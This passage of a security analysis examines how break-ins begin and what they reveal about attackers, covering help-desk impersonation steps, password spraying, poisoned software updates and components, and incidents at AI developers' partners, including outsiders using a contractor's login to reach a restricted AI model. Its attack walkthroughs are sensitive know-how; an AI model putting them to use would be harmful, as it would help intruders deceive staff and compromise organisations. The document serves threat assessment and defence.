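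Breach statistics may also put some advanced operations in the wrong category. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category typically includes cases in which the earliest sign of an intruder is a login with a valid password. If a group entered through a zero-day, collected passwords and came back with them a year later, the surviving logs might show only the password login. Investigators could then record an advanced operation as an easy one. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the evidence needed to correct the mistake is missing.

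Intruders also destroy evidence deliberately. Mandiant found a suspected state group that removed login records, altered the timestamps on files and deleted its malware from disk while it kept running in memory. The group stayed undetected for several years.

BRICKSTORM is an extreme case, but spies in general stay longer. Mandiant's median dwell time was 122 days for espionage, 14 days for all cases and nine days for ransomware. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. An intrusion that began in 2023 and is still going on adds nothing to the median, so the real figure for espionage is probably higher. (The 393 days for BRICKSTORM is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122.)

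Long dwell times are weaker evidence of technical skill than they might seem. The North Korean IT workers also had a median dwell time of 122 days, and they got in by applying for jobs. Mandiant says sophisticated groups use custom malware when they need it, but often prefer stolen passwords and the tools already on a victim's systems, a practice known as living off the land. This supports Joyce's account of what state hackers prefer.

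### From shares of breaches to a state's abilities

The statistics are quite good evidence about where most detected losses begin. Two companies using different methods both rank exploited flaws as the most common starting point, at almost the same percentage, and Verizon's separate patching data show that many organisations leave known flaws open for weeks. A developer can reasonably start by patching systems that face the internet and, where its work is in the cloud, by defending against telephone deception.

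This ranking may not last. Both datasets end in 2025, before models like Claude Mythos Preview made zero-days much easier to find. Verizon did examine 793 users whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. They mostly wanted help with familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques observed had at most one known hacking tool. But this sample is selective too, because a state agency that ran a model on its own computers would not appear in Anthropic's data.

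Breach percentages also don't measure the probability of suffering a breach. Verizon printed a warning about this from the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue, who notes that the data leave out failed attacks. The omission matters little to ordinary companies, but it is a serious gap when judging what a state can do.

A hypothetical group tries known flaws first, then deception, and uses a zero-day only when both fail. Of the 100 companies it attacks, 80 have an unpatched flaw, 15 have an employee who falls for a deceptive phone call, and five have neither weakness. A complete list of its break-ins would show zero-days in 5 percent of cases. That figure mainly reflects how well the companies were defended, since the group used a zero-day at all five that had neither weakness.

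A group without any zero-days would break into 95 of the same companies and fail at the other five. Its failures would never enter the statistics, and its 95 successes would look just like the first group's. The two groups would differ only at the five hardest targets, where detection is least likely and logs are most likely to have expired. Breach statistics therefore can't set an upper limit on what a state could do to an AI developer that had closed the easy routes.

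## Break-ins that began with staff, help desks and passwords

Investigations of individual cases sometimes show how much skill an intruder needed after the first step, which breach percentages can't. In many of the best-documented recent cases, the intruder first talked someone into giving them access or guessed a password.

### How a caller gets past a login

Most large companies use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the employee's phone. Employees forget passwords and lose phones, so companies need a help desk that can reset passwords and register new phones. A caller who convinces the help desk that he is an employee may get a new password and have the codes sent to his own phone.

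FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the agencies and their foreign partners updated in July 2025, explains how a loose group of English-speaking criminals does this:

1. They choose an employee, often one with high-level access, and collect personal details from social media, business websites and leaked databases.
2. They telephone the help desk to learn what it requires before it will reset a password.
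3. They make more calls, to the help desk and to employees, to gather the answers they need.
4. They call as the employee and ask the help desk to reset the password, move the MFA to a device they control, or both.
5. They log in, register MFA devices of their own and install ordinary remote-support software so that they can return.

Ordinary MFA doesn't stop an intruder who has registered his own device as the second factor. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes callers who, after a password reset, added their own authenticator app or phone to the victim's account, so they could supply the login code themselves. Even a physical security key doesn't help if the help desk will replace it with a weaker method over the phone.

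Sometimes the callers may not need much research. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox obtained recordings in which the caller said he had no password and the agent offered to give him one. Clorox also alleges that agents reset MFA and changed the phone numbers that received login codes. According to Carrier Management (2025), the transcripts allegedly show that agents didn't check the caller's identity, for example by asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox put its losses at $380 million, according to The Record. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it had performed them reasonably. The account of the calls comes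 from Clorox's allegations, and the lawsuit quotes only parts of them.

### The attack on Marks and Spencer

Archie Norman, the chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S), told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that intruders got in on 17 April 2025 by posing as a particular person and giving that person's details. M&S noticed them two days later. It had trebled its security staff to 80 and doubled its security spending over the previous two or three years. But about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and the intruders needed to deceive only one of them.

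Norman said the entry also involved a third party, which he didn't name. According to a commentary from King's College London, the attackers seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), M&S's help-desk supplier, told Parliament that it had found no sign of compromise in its own network and that the breach took place in M&S's environment, according to Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract following spring cyber attack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tata Consultancy Services Refutes Losing M&S Contract After Cyber-Attack* reported that TCS also denied that it had lost the help-desk contract because of the attack.

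TCS's statement about its network doesn't show what its help desk did. If an impostor calls and persuades a help-desk agent to reset a client's password, the intruder doesn't need to enter the supplier's network. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened at M&S.

Norman estimated that the attack would cost M&S £300 million in profit before insurance. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) put adjusted profit at £671.4 million, down from £881.1 million. That figure includes £100 million from insurers, so without insurance the fall would have been about £310 million, although other things also affected the year's profit. M&S recorded £131.3 million of incident costs separately. It lost roughly £10 million in profit for each week without online sales. Much of the damage came from M&S shutting down its own systems to contain the attack, so the size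 of the loss is a poor guide to the intruders' skill.

British authorities arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S and two other retailers (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*). Two members of Scattered Spider, aged 18 and 20, later pleaded guilty to a different attack, on London's public transport authority (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*), and each received five and a half years in prison (Poireault, 2026, *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed*). American prosecutors also allege that the older man and other members carried out 120 intrusions in just over three years and collected at least $115 million in ransoms. If small groups of young criminals can carry out such attacks, a state certainly can too.

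### Callers who posed as IT support

Callers can also pretend to be the help desk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a campaign against companies that keep customer records with Salesforce, an online service. The caller posed as IT support and guided an employee to the page where Salesforce users connect outside applications. The employee entered a code that connected the caller's copy of Salesforce's own data-export tool, and the caller could then copy the company's records.

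In this version, the employee who approves the connection is authorized to log in, so MFA again gives little protection. In every case Google observed, the callers manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. In March, three months before Google's report, Salesforce had warned its customers about such calls (Fortune, 2025).

Google published its findings on 4 June and later disclosed that similar activity had affected one of its own Salesforce databases that month. The intruders took contact details for small and medium-sized businesses, which Google described as basic and largely public. So the campaign reached a leading AI developer, but as far as Google has disclosed, the intruders did not get close to its models. The stolen contacts might still help someone make the next phone call more convincing.

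Intruders who got in through the same kind of telephone call varied a lot in technical skill. One copied data in small pieces and had only about 10 percent of it when the victim cut off access. Another ran small test queries first and then quickly took entire tables.

### North Korean workers under false names

The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases deceived companies during recruitment. The companies that hired them gave them accounts and a way to pass MFA, so they could log in like ordinary staff without needing to deceive the help desk.

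Mandiant attributes the rise in its overall median dwell time, from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, largely to these workers and to long-running espionage. It recommends that companies watch for unusual account behaviour among employees and remote contractors, because checking identity only at login won't catch someone whose account is genuine.

This is the clearest recent example of a state using deception to gain access on a large scale. Someone hired under false pretenses at an AI developer would start with an insider's access. But a job with access to model weights probably involves a harder interview and a closer background check than most remote contract work, so success at ordinary companies is only weak evidence that the same method would work at an AI developer.

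### The old test account at Microsoft

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into Microsoft's corporate email by guessing a password. In its first announcement, Microsoft (2024) said the intrusion began in late November 2023 and its security team detected it on 12 January 2024. The intruders read the email of senior leaders and staff in the cybersecurity, legal and other departments. At first, they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

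Microsoft (2024) explained how the SVR did it in technical guidance published six days after the announcement. The hackers used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Someone who tries three passwords on each of 200 accounts gets 600 guesses, but no account records more than three failures, which may be too few to lock it. As further precautions, the SVR tried only a limited number of accounts and sent its attempts through home internet connections, which made them look as if they came from ordinary users.

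One guess worked on an old test account that had no MFA. The intruders then took several more steps:

- They found an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It used OAuth, a standard that lets one application act inside another with a user's permission.
- They created malicious OAuth applications of their own, and a new user account to approve them.
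- They used the old test application to give the new ones access to employees' mailboxes.

In *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, Schneier (2024) asked how a test account could have access to executives' email and why it had no two-factor login. The guidance partly answers his first question. The account led to an application with far more access than a test should have. Finding and misusing that application took the intruders considerably more knowledge than guessing the password.

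Microsoft stressed that the attack did not exploit a flaw in its products. It concluded that it had to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even where this would disrupt its business. It also said that if the same team set up the test system today, company policy would require MFA. MFA would probably have stopped this particular entry, but we don't know what the SVR would have tried next.

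In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the SVR had reached source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the SVR had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The SVR had also increased some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, as much as tenfold in February. The March update did not mention AI systems. If a developer sends passwords or access keys by email, an intruder who can read only its email may soon be able to get into its other systems.

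### Whether this is the main way in for states

The SVR also deceives individuals. A February 2024 advisory from Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, describes SVR hackers who had a victim's password and repeatedly sent login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepted one. The hackers then registered their own device to keep their access. Some organisations kept them out by restricting which devices could register.

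None of these cases shows a state service telephoning a help desk. A state might avoid such calls because they can leave a recording of the caller's voice, as the Clorox calls did, and a suspicious agent might warn the security team. The caller also benefits from speaking the employees' language well, which may deter some states. But states may still make such calls often without the public hearing about them, since a spy who resets one password and quietly reads email doesn't cause the kind of publicity these cases received. The Salesforce callers demanded payment, M&S had to stop selling online, and Clorox went to court and quoted the calls.

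Exploited flaws led both Mandiant's and Verizon's overall lists of how break-ins began, so it is too strong to call deceived staff and weak passwords the dominant route, even for break-ins in general. For states, the evidence supports only the claim that they deceive staff and exploit weak passwords, and that these methods sometimes work against very capable companies. Microsoft's description of the SVR lists several other ways in, including supply-chain attacks and exploits against victims' own servers.

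### What a cheap entry reveals about the intruder

The SVR case is especially useful because separate evidence shows what the intruder could do. Microsoft says that in some highly targeted cases the SVR has used advanced techniques to tamper with the systems that check identities. Someone who judged the SVR only by the password it guessed would have badly underestimated it, though another group that guesses passwords may have no better methods.

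Simple entry methods also do little to distinguish spies from criminals. The FBI and CISA advisory lists repeated login requests among Scattered Spider's methods, and the group also registers its own devices afterwards. At that stage, a victim would see much the same activity from Scattered Spider as from the SVR.

An unskilled break-in and the skilled work that follows may come from different groups. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common starting point was access that another group had already gained. The median delay in passing access from one group to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

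An intruder's behavior inside the network is usually better evidence of who they work for than how they got in. Suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an intruder works for a state, and that states begin with an easy method in 70 percent of their break-ins and criminals in 90 percent. Finding that the intruder used an easy method lowers the chance of a state to about 16 percent. Suppose the developer then learns that the intruder spent seven weeks reading executives' email and demanded nothing. If half of state intruders who got in by an easy method would do that, but only 2 percent of criminals who got in that way, the chance rises to about 83 percent.

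These numbers are invented, and real behaviour is harder to classify. Scattered Spider's members copy source code and search their victims' email and chat messages for signs that anyone has noticed them. They often join the conference calls in which the security team discusses how to remove them. An investigator who treated this behaviour as proof that an intelligence service was responsible would sometimes blame a state for break-ins carried out by teenagers.

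## Break-ins that came through suppliers and shared software

The M&S intruders had to deceive someone at M&S or at a contractor's support desk, but an intruder who corrupts something a company already trusts may not have to deceive anyone at the company. The company might follow the standard advice to keep its software current and install a poisoned update, a new version of a program with malicious code added. Its programmers might include a poisoned open-source component, a piece of free code that many products share. Or the intruder might steal the keys that one online service holds to its customers' accounts on another service, which requires no malicious code inside the company.

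Statistics on third-party breaches can include all of these. The work behind them ranges from taking over one person's account to years of preparation.

### Poisoned updates at SolarWinds and Notepad++

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program large organisations use to manage their networks. GAO, the US government's audit office, attributes the attack on SolarWinds to the SVR, the Russian service that guessed a Microsoft password three years later. According to SolarWinds, the intruders were in its systems by January 2019, where they read email and studied how the company developed its software. In October 2019 they tested whether they could slip harmless code into Orion. Between March and June 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly released versions of Orion that contained the intruders' implant, SUNBURST.

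The intruders attacked SolarWinds's build process, in which computers turn source code into a finished product, with a tool that inserted SUNBURST. They did not change the source code that the company's programmers wrote and could read. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that attacking the build process made the method easier to reuse against other software makers.

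Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access. Only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the intruders' server. SolarWinds worked this out from a sample of internet address look-ups, and it had an obvious interest in a low number, but Microsoft's count was similar. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke of nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The wider campaign also had some victims who didn't use SolarWinds's products.

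Smith also said the operation probably took at least a thousand very skilled engineers, the headcount RAND gives for OC5, its highest level. Microsoft estimated the figure from the engineering steps it had seen. As one of the victims, it had some incentive to describe the attackers as formidable.

FireEye discovered SUNBURST because the intruders had also broken into FireEye. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff then worked on the case almost around the clock. The earliest trace they could find was on a server running Orion, so they took the whole program apart and found the implant. They told SolarWinds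 on 12 December, about nine months after the first poisoned release. One of the most elaborate espionage operations on record was thus discovered through a device registration, a step that Scattered Spider's callers also take after a password reset.

Other intruders have tampered with software updates with much less work. Notepad++ is a free text editor with tens of millions of downloads, according to TechBriefly (2026). In 2025 intruders broke into a server where the web-hosting company Hostinger kept the editor's website. They searched the server specifically for Notepad++ and could then redirect some of the editor's requests for updates. The updater didn't properly check what it received. Routine maintenance on 2 September cut off the intruders' access to the server, but they could still use stolen credentials to redirect requests until 2 December.

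Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) found attacks on only about a dozen machines, which belonged to a government body in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam and a few individuals. Kaspersky mostly sees machines that run its own products, so the real number is probably higher. Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) attributes the operation, with moderate confidence, to Lotus Blossom, an espionage group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group didn't rely on zero-days.

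### Poisoned components in XZ Utils and Axios

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan contributed good work to the project for over two years and gradually gained authority over it, including the right to release new versions. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in a part of XZ that other programs can load.

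The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to load a library from systemd, another basic part of Linux, and that library loaded XZ. The backdoor then checked the start of each login session for hidden commands from the attacker.

Jia Tan released the first backdoored version in February 2024. According to van Rens, the software company Red Hat began to see errors from it in early March, and Jia Tan and a second contributor, Hans Jansen, then urged Linux distributors to adopt a corrected version. Most distributors test new versions at length before including them in stable releases, so the backdoor had reached relatively few machines when Andres Freund found it in late March.

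Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. Fedele writes that Freund noticed logins on a test machine taking about half a second longer than expected, and spent several hours tracing the cause. Had the backdoor reached the stable releases, it could have given attackers access to hundreds of millions of machines. The accidental discovery suggests that routine checks would not have caught it soon, so similar backdoors may exist elsewhere, but we can't estimate how many from one case.

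In 2026, North Korean hackers poisoned a much more popular component, Axios, without such patience. Programmers use this JavaScript package to send requests over the internet. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that on 31 March someone took over a maintainer's account, changed its email address and released two versions of Axios that depended on a malicious package. Installing either version automatically ran a script that downloaded an implant for Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to delete itself.

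Larsen and colleagues attribute the poisoning of Axios to UNC1069, a North Korea-linked group that mainly seeks money, because the implant was an updated version of one the group had used before and its servers overlapped with the group's. The poisoned versions were available for about three hours. Axios usually has over 100 million downloads a week, so three hours of average traffic would be about 1.8 million. Many of those would have been older, safe versions, so probably far fewer machines were infected.

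Other attacks of this kind have also been linked to North Korea. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages, and that generative AI was helping the hackers disguise their malware. *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar link for packages written in the Rust programming language. Hackers without state backing can also carry out such attacks. In the weeks before the Axios attack, a group called TeamPCP poisoned several other open-source projects to steal passwords for later extortion.

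### Keys stolen from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers. It uses OAuth tokens, which work as digital keys, to access the sales records those companies keep in Salesforce. In August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 stole these tokens from Salesloft, the company behind Drift.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the thieves used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google later warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen, because the thieves had also targeted tokens for other services, including email, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025). In the telephone campaign against Salesforce users, callers had to talk employees into connecting a malicious application, whereas these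 thieves stole the tokens of a legitimate application that employees had already connected.

Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Over 11 days, that is more than 60 organisations a day, though the figure doesn't account for the work of stealing the tokens beforehand. The Hacker News (2025) reported that investigators considered the thefts opportunistic. The thieves seem to have been less interested in particular victims than in what the data might contain. They searched it for passwords and access keys, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. They may have become more selective afterwards, since a thief with hundreds of companies' keys can choose which to use and which to sell.

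### Cheap suppliers and expensive ones

| Case | Known preparation | Number reached | Number actually wanted | Time until discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | At least 14 months inside the supplier | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 | About nine months | FireEye investigated an unfamiliar phone |
| Notepad++ | A break-in at its web host | About a dozen machines seen | Probably the same machines | About six months | Victims traced incidents to the editor |
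| XZ Utils | Over two years of useful work | Mostly test versions of Linux | Unknown | About a month | Freund noticed slow logins |
| Axios | Takeover of one account | Unknown, perhaps very many | No sign of selection | About three hours | Google spotted the added package |
| Salesloft Drift | Theft of tokens from one company | Over 700 organisations, potentially | No sign of selection | Within weeks | Google and Mandiant investigated |

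*Time until discovery runs from the first poisoned release or first known theft.*

An analyst could put every row of this table under "third party". In the Drift and Axios cases, the supplier was an easy way to reach many victims at once, while in the SolarWinds case a state did its most difficult work at the supplier. The category therefore doesn't show how capable the attacker was, and a developer that reads about third-party breaches shouldn't assume that the attackers had no other way in.

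You can't tell how much effort or skill an attack took from its form either. XZ and Axios were both poisoned components, but XZ took two years of preparation and Axios may have taken very little. SolarWinds and Notepad++ were both poisoned updates, and investigators blame state-aligned spies for both, but only SolarWinds required the intruders to rebuild part of a supplier's production process without anyone noticing.

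Victims often can't tell from their own records how much skill a break-in through a supplier took. An Orion customer would have seen an ordinary update from its usual supplier whether the intruders had spent two years on it or an afternoon. The evidence of their skill was on SolarWinds's computers, and investigators looked there only after FireEye had found the implant. If the victim or the supplier doesn't investigate that far, an advanced operation can be counted in the statistics as a break-in caused by the supplier's carelessness.

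XZ is limited evidence about states because public evidence doesn't establish that the contributor worked for a government. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, searched the project's history for clues to his employer. The work took patience and a good knowledge of Linux, but perhaps not much money. Even five people working full-time for two years would have spent only ten person-years, a tenth of what RAND allows for a single OC4 operation. A state is still a plausible culprit, since few criminals would wait two years to be paid.

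The SolarWinds operation may also have begun with an easy route. The company never established how the intruders first got in. It ruled out a known, unpatched flaw and concluded that the likely routes were a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, or social engineering such as a deceptive email. If it was password guessing, the same service would have used the same simple method first at SolarWinds and later at Microsoft, and the two cases would differ only in what it did once inside.

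A state might put so much work into a supplier partly because that work is spread over many victims. If Smith's estimate of a thousand engineers is right and the operation had about 100 victims, it took roughly ten engineers per victim, which is the team size RAND gives for a criminal syndicate at OC3. A state that wouldn't assign a thousand engineers to any one of those victims might still do so for all of them together. If the state wanted only one AI developer, a supplier that served thousands of other companies would be worth less to it, unless the developer was very hard to enter directly.

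### Whether such attacks are too noisy for a state

One could reasonably doubt that a careful state would choose to attack through a supplier, because a poisoned product can reach thousands of organisations that the attacker has no interest in, and any of them might notice the attack. *SolarWinds hack result of a “multi-decade” effort by cyber attackers* (Devanesan, 2021) reports that Smith called the SolarWinds attack "reckless" because of its breadth. He was more worried, though, about the danger to everyone else than about the danger to the SVR.

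In an invented example, each of 18,000 recipients has a 1 in 20,000 chance of noticing an implant that does almost nothing. The chance that none of them notices is about 41 percent. The intruders also actively work inside 100 networks, with a 1 percent chance of discovery in each, so the chance that none of those victims notices is about 37 percent. The whole operation therefore has only about a 15 percent chance of staying secret. The unwanted recipients cut the chance of secrecy by more than half, but secrecy would have been practically impossible if the intruders had been equally active in all 18,000 networks.

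SUNBURST went to everyone who installed the update, but the SVR then broke further into only a small number of those networks, by hand. Mandia wrote that inside FireEye, the intruders went after only specific information and people. Marco Rubio, then vice chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, said they also took great care to use separate servers and methods for each victim, so that clues from one network would be of little help in another.

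This worked quite well. As far as the public accounts show, none of the thousands of recipients the intruders had no interest in exposed the operation in nine months. A victim they had chosen, a firm that investigated break-ins, discovered it. The objection is stronger for XZ, because a bystander found the backdoor before the attacker had any known chance to use it.

Later attackers have sent malicious code to fewer unintended recipients. The Notepad++ intruders sent malicious updates only to selected machines, and Kaspersky found that they changed their methods and servers about once a month. Even so, Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that by early December 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations that had traced incidents to Notepad++.

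Another group limited how long it served altered files instead of who received them. Between April and July 2026, it repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, a Hong Kong-registered company that makes a backup program. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), the attackers restored the original files after five to ten minutes each time, a tactic Google had never seen before. If every copy of a program checked for updates once a day at a random time, a ten-minute window would reach about 0.7 percent of copies.

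Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026) report in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* that on 28 May their company, ManageEngine, saw AOMEI's backup program install a remote-control tool on the machines of two unrelated customers in different countries. Anyone who inspected AOMEI's servers at any other time would have found nothing wrong. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that AOMEI found traces of the intrusion only in July, after ManageEngine told it exactly when the tampering had happened. Nobody knows who the attackers were. Their malware shut itself down on computers that appeared to be in China, which may be a clue to their identity or an attempt to mislead.

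Even if the attackers follow up on only some victims, all of the victims share one way in, so a single discovery endangers the whole operation. The day after FireEye told SolarWinds about the SUNBURST implant, FireEye published technical signs that let anyone search for it. FireEye also found a feature in the implant that could shut it down, and used it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, each additional victim lowers the stealth of a supplier attack, so the state should save the attack for when many valuable targets are within reach.

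The SVR may have kept some access, however, because shutting SUNBURST down didn't remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network. In a later report quoted by House Oversight Democrats (2022), GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access. Six agencies said they didn't have enough records to work out what had happened on their networks.

### Being reached and being wanted

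A company that finds tampered software on its computers needs to know whether the intruders were after that company in particular. On SolarWinds's figures, fewer than 1 in 180 of the customers that downloaded SUNBURST were hacked. A leading AI developer couldn't have assumed its own risk was that low, because the intruders chose victims for the information they held. An organisation that received the malicious Notepad++ update couldn't have assumed so either, because the intruders sent it to so few machines that receiving it was itself a sign that they had chosen the recipient.

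An AI developer would have learned much less from finding the Axios implant. A programmer could have picked it up by installing an update during the three hours when the infected version was available, and the group behind it usually wanted money. But Larsen and colleagues warned that the recent package attacks might have put hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords and keys into circulation. A state that wanted model weights could buy one of those keys from the thieves, and the developer's investigators might then trace the break-in to an indiscriminate attack by somebody else.

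## Incidents at the partners of AI developers

A state that wants an AI developer's secrets can also look for them at the developer's partners, meaning any outside firms or people with access to its models, data, code or premises. Developers rent computers, hire outside testers, buy training data and give chosen customers early access to new models. The SolarWinds and Axios intruders used a supplier's software to reach its users. But a partner may itself hold the secrets a state wants, in which case the state can steal them without entering the developer's network.

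### What each kind of partner holds

| Partner | What it may hold | What a thief could do with it | Public case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Weights of the models it runs, keys to the developer's systems | Copy the model | None of those below |
| Inference firm, which runs models for other companies | Customers' own models, data and keys | Copy those models, or use the keys elsewhere | Fireworks AI, October 2026 |
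| Outside tester or early-access customer | Permission to use an unreleased model | Use the model, perhaps imitate it | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Data supplier | Training tasks, marking rules, knowledge of the developer's habits | Train a similar model, or find a way in | Mercor, 2026 |
| Software service | Contact details and support records of staff and customers | Make the next deception more convincing | Google's Salesforce database, June 2025 |

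Few of these partners need a copy of the model's weights. A company that runs a model for customers normally has to keep one on its machines, but a tester can send the model questions over the internet, as an ordinary user does. Someone who breaks into a tester can therefore use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account, whereas someone who copies the weights can use them indefinitely.

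A partner that has neither a model's weights nor access to the model can still leak training know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A data supplier, for example, may know which tasks a developer pays experts to write and how the developer marks the answers, which would help a rival train a similar model.

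### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says about 40 more organisations received access for defensive work. A small group of enthusiasts who track unreleased AI models in a private online chat gained access to the model on the day it was announced.

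One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that the Mercor material described Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess the model's online address. The group presumably needed both the login and the address, so minor losses at two partners together gave it access to one of the most closely restricted AI models.

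The group used the model regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg reported it on 21 April, and proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models and avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that nobody would notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

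Nobody has suggested that the group obtained the model's weights, but just using this particular model could have been very valuable to an intelligence agency. An agency with the same login could have asked for exploits against software that its future victims run, and kept them after Anthropic closed the account. It would have had to limit its requests, since heavy use of a contractor's account might attract attention.

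David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get access, China already had it. The route was easy, but that only shows that China could have taken it. His better argument was that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it or losing a password during the year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 86 percent.

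The Mercor breach is harder to assess. The Mythos case shows that the breach exposed something about how Anthropic sets up its models, but not whether it exposed anything about how Anthropic trains them.

### Fireworks AI and three of its customers

Fireworks AI sells access to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and helps companies train and run their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to its bulletins, as summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder reached settings that customers used for evaluating models, which contained keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks hasn't said how the intruder obtained the credentials.

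A second break-in followed on 24 October, through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. For Fireworks's customers, the failure was at a partner of their partner, a company many of them had probably never heard of.

Fireworks blames a well-known criminal group for the early October break-in, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company sees both incidents as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which attackers hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Fireworks didn't say who was responsible for the second break-in, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

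Three customers have published their own accounts. Uber said in its notice that a provider warned it on 9 October about stolen credentials, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber didn't name the provider, but the press identified it as Fireworks. Uber then cut its connections to the provider, but the intruder had already read the data on 7 October, one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Lilly (2026) reports in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* that over 149,000 people were affected. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the provider, and David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. The intruder logged in with the provider's valid credentials, so the activity may have looked like the provider's normal work.

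The coding company Cursor lost much more than the data it had shared. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the attacker went from one system to the next:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, and used it to copy records of coding sessions from a shared storage area. Cursor had permission to train models on these records.
2. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. They gave the attacker a way into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use.
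3. In those tools the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and further credentials.
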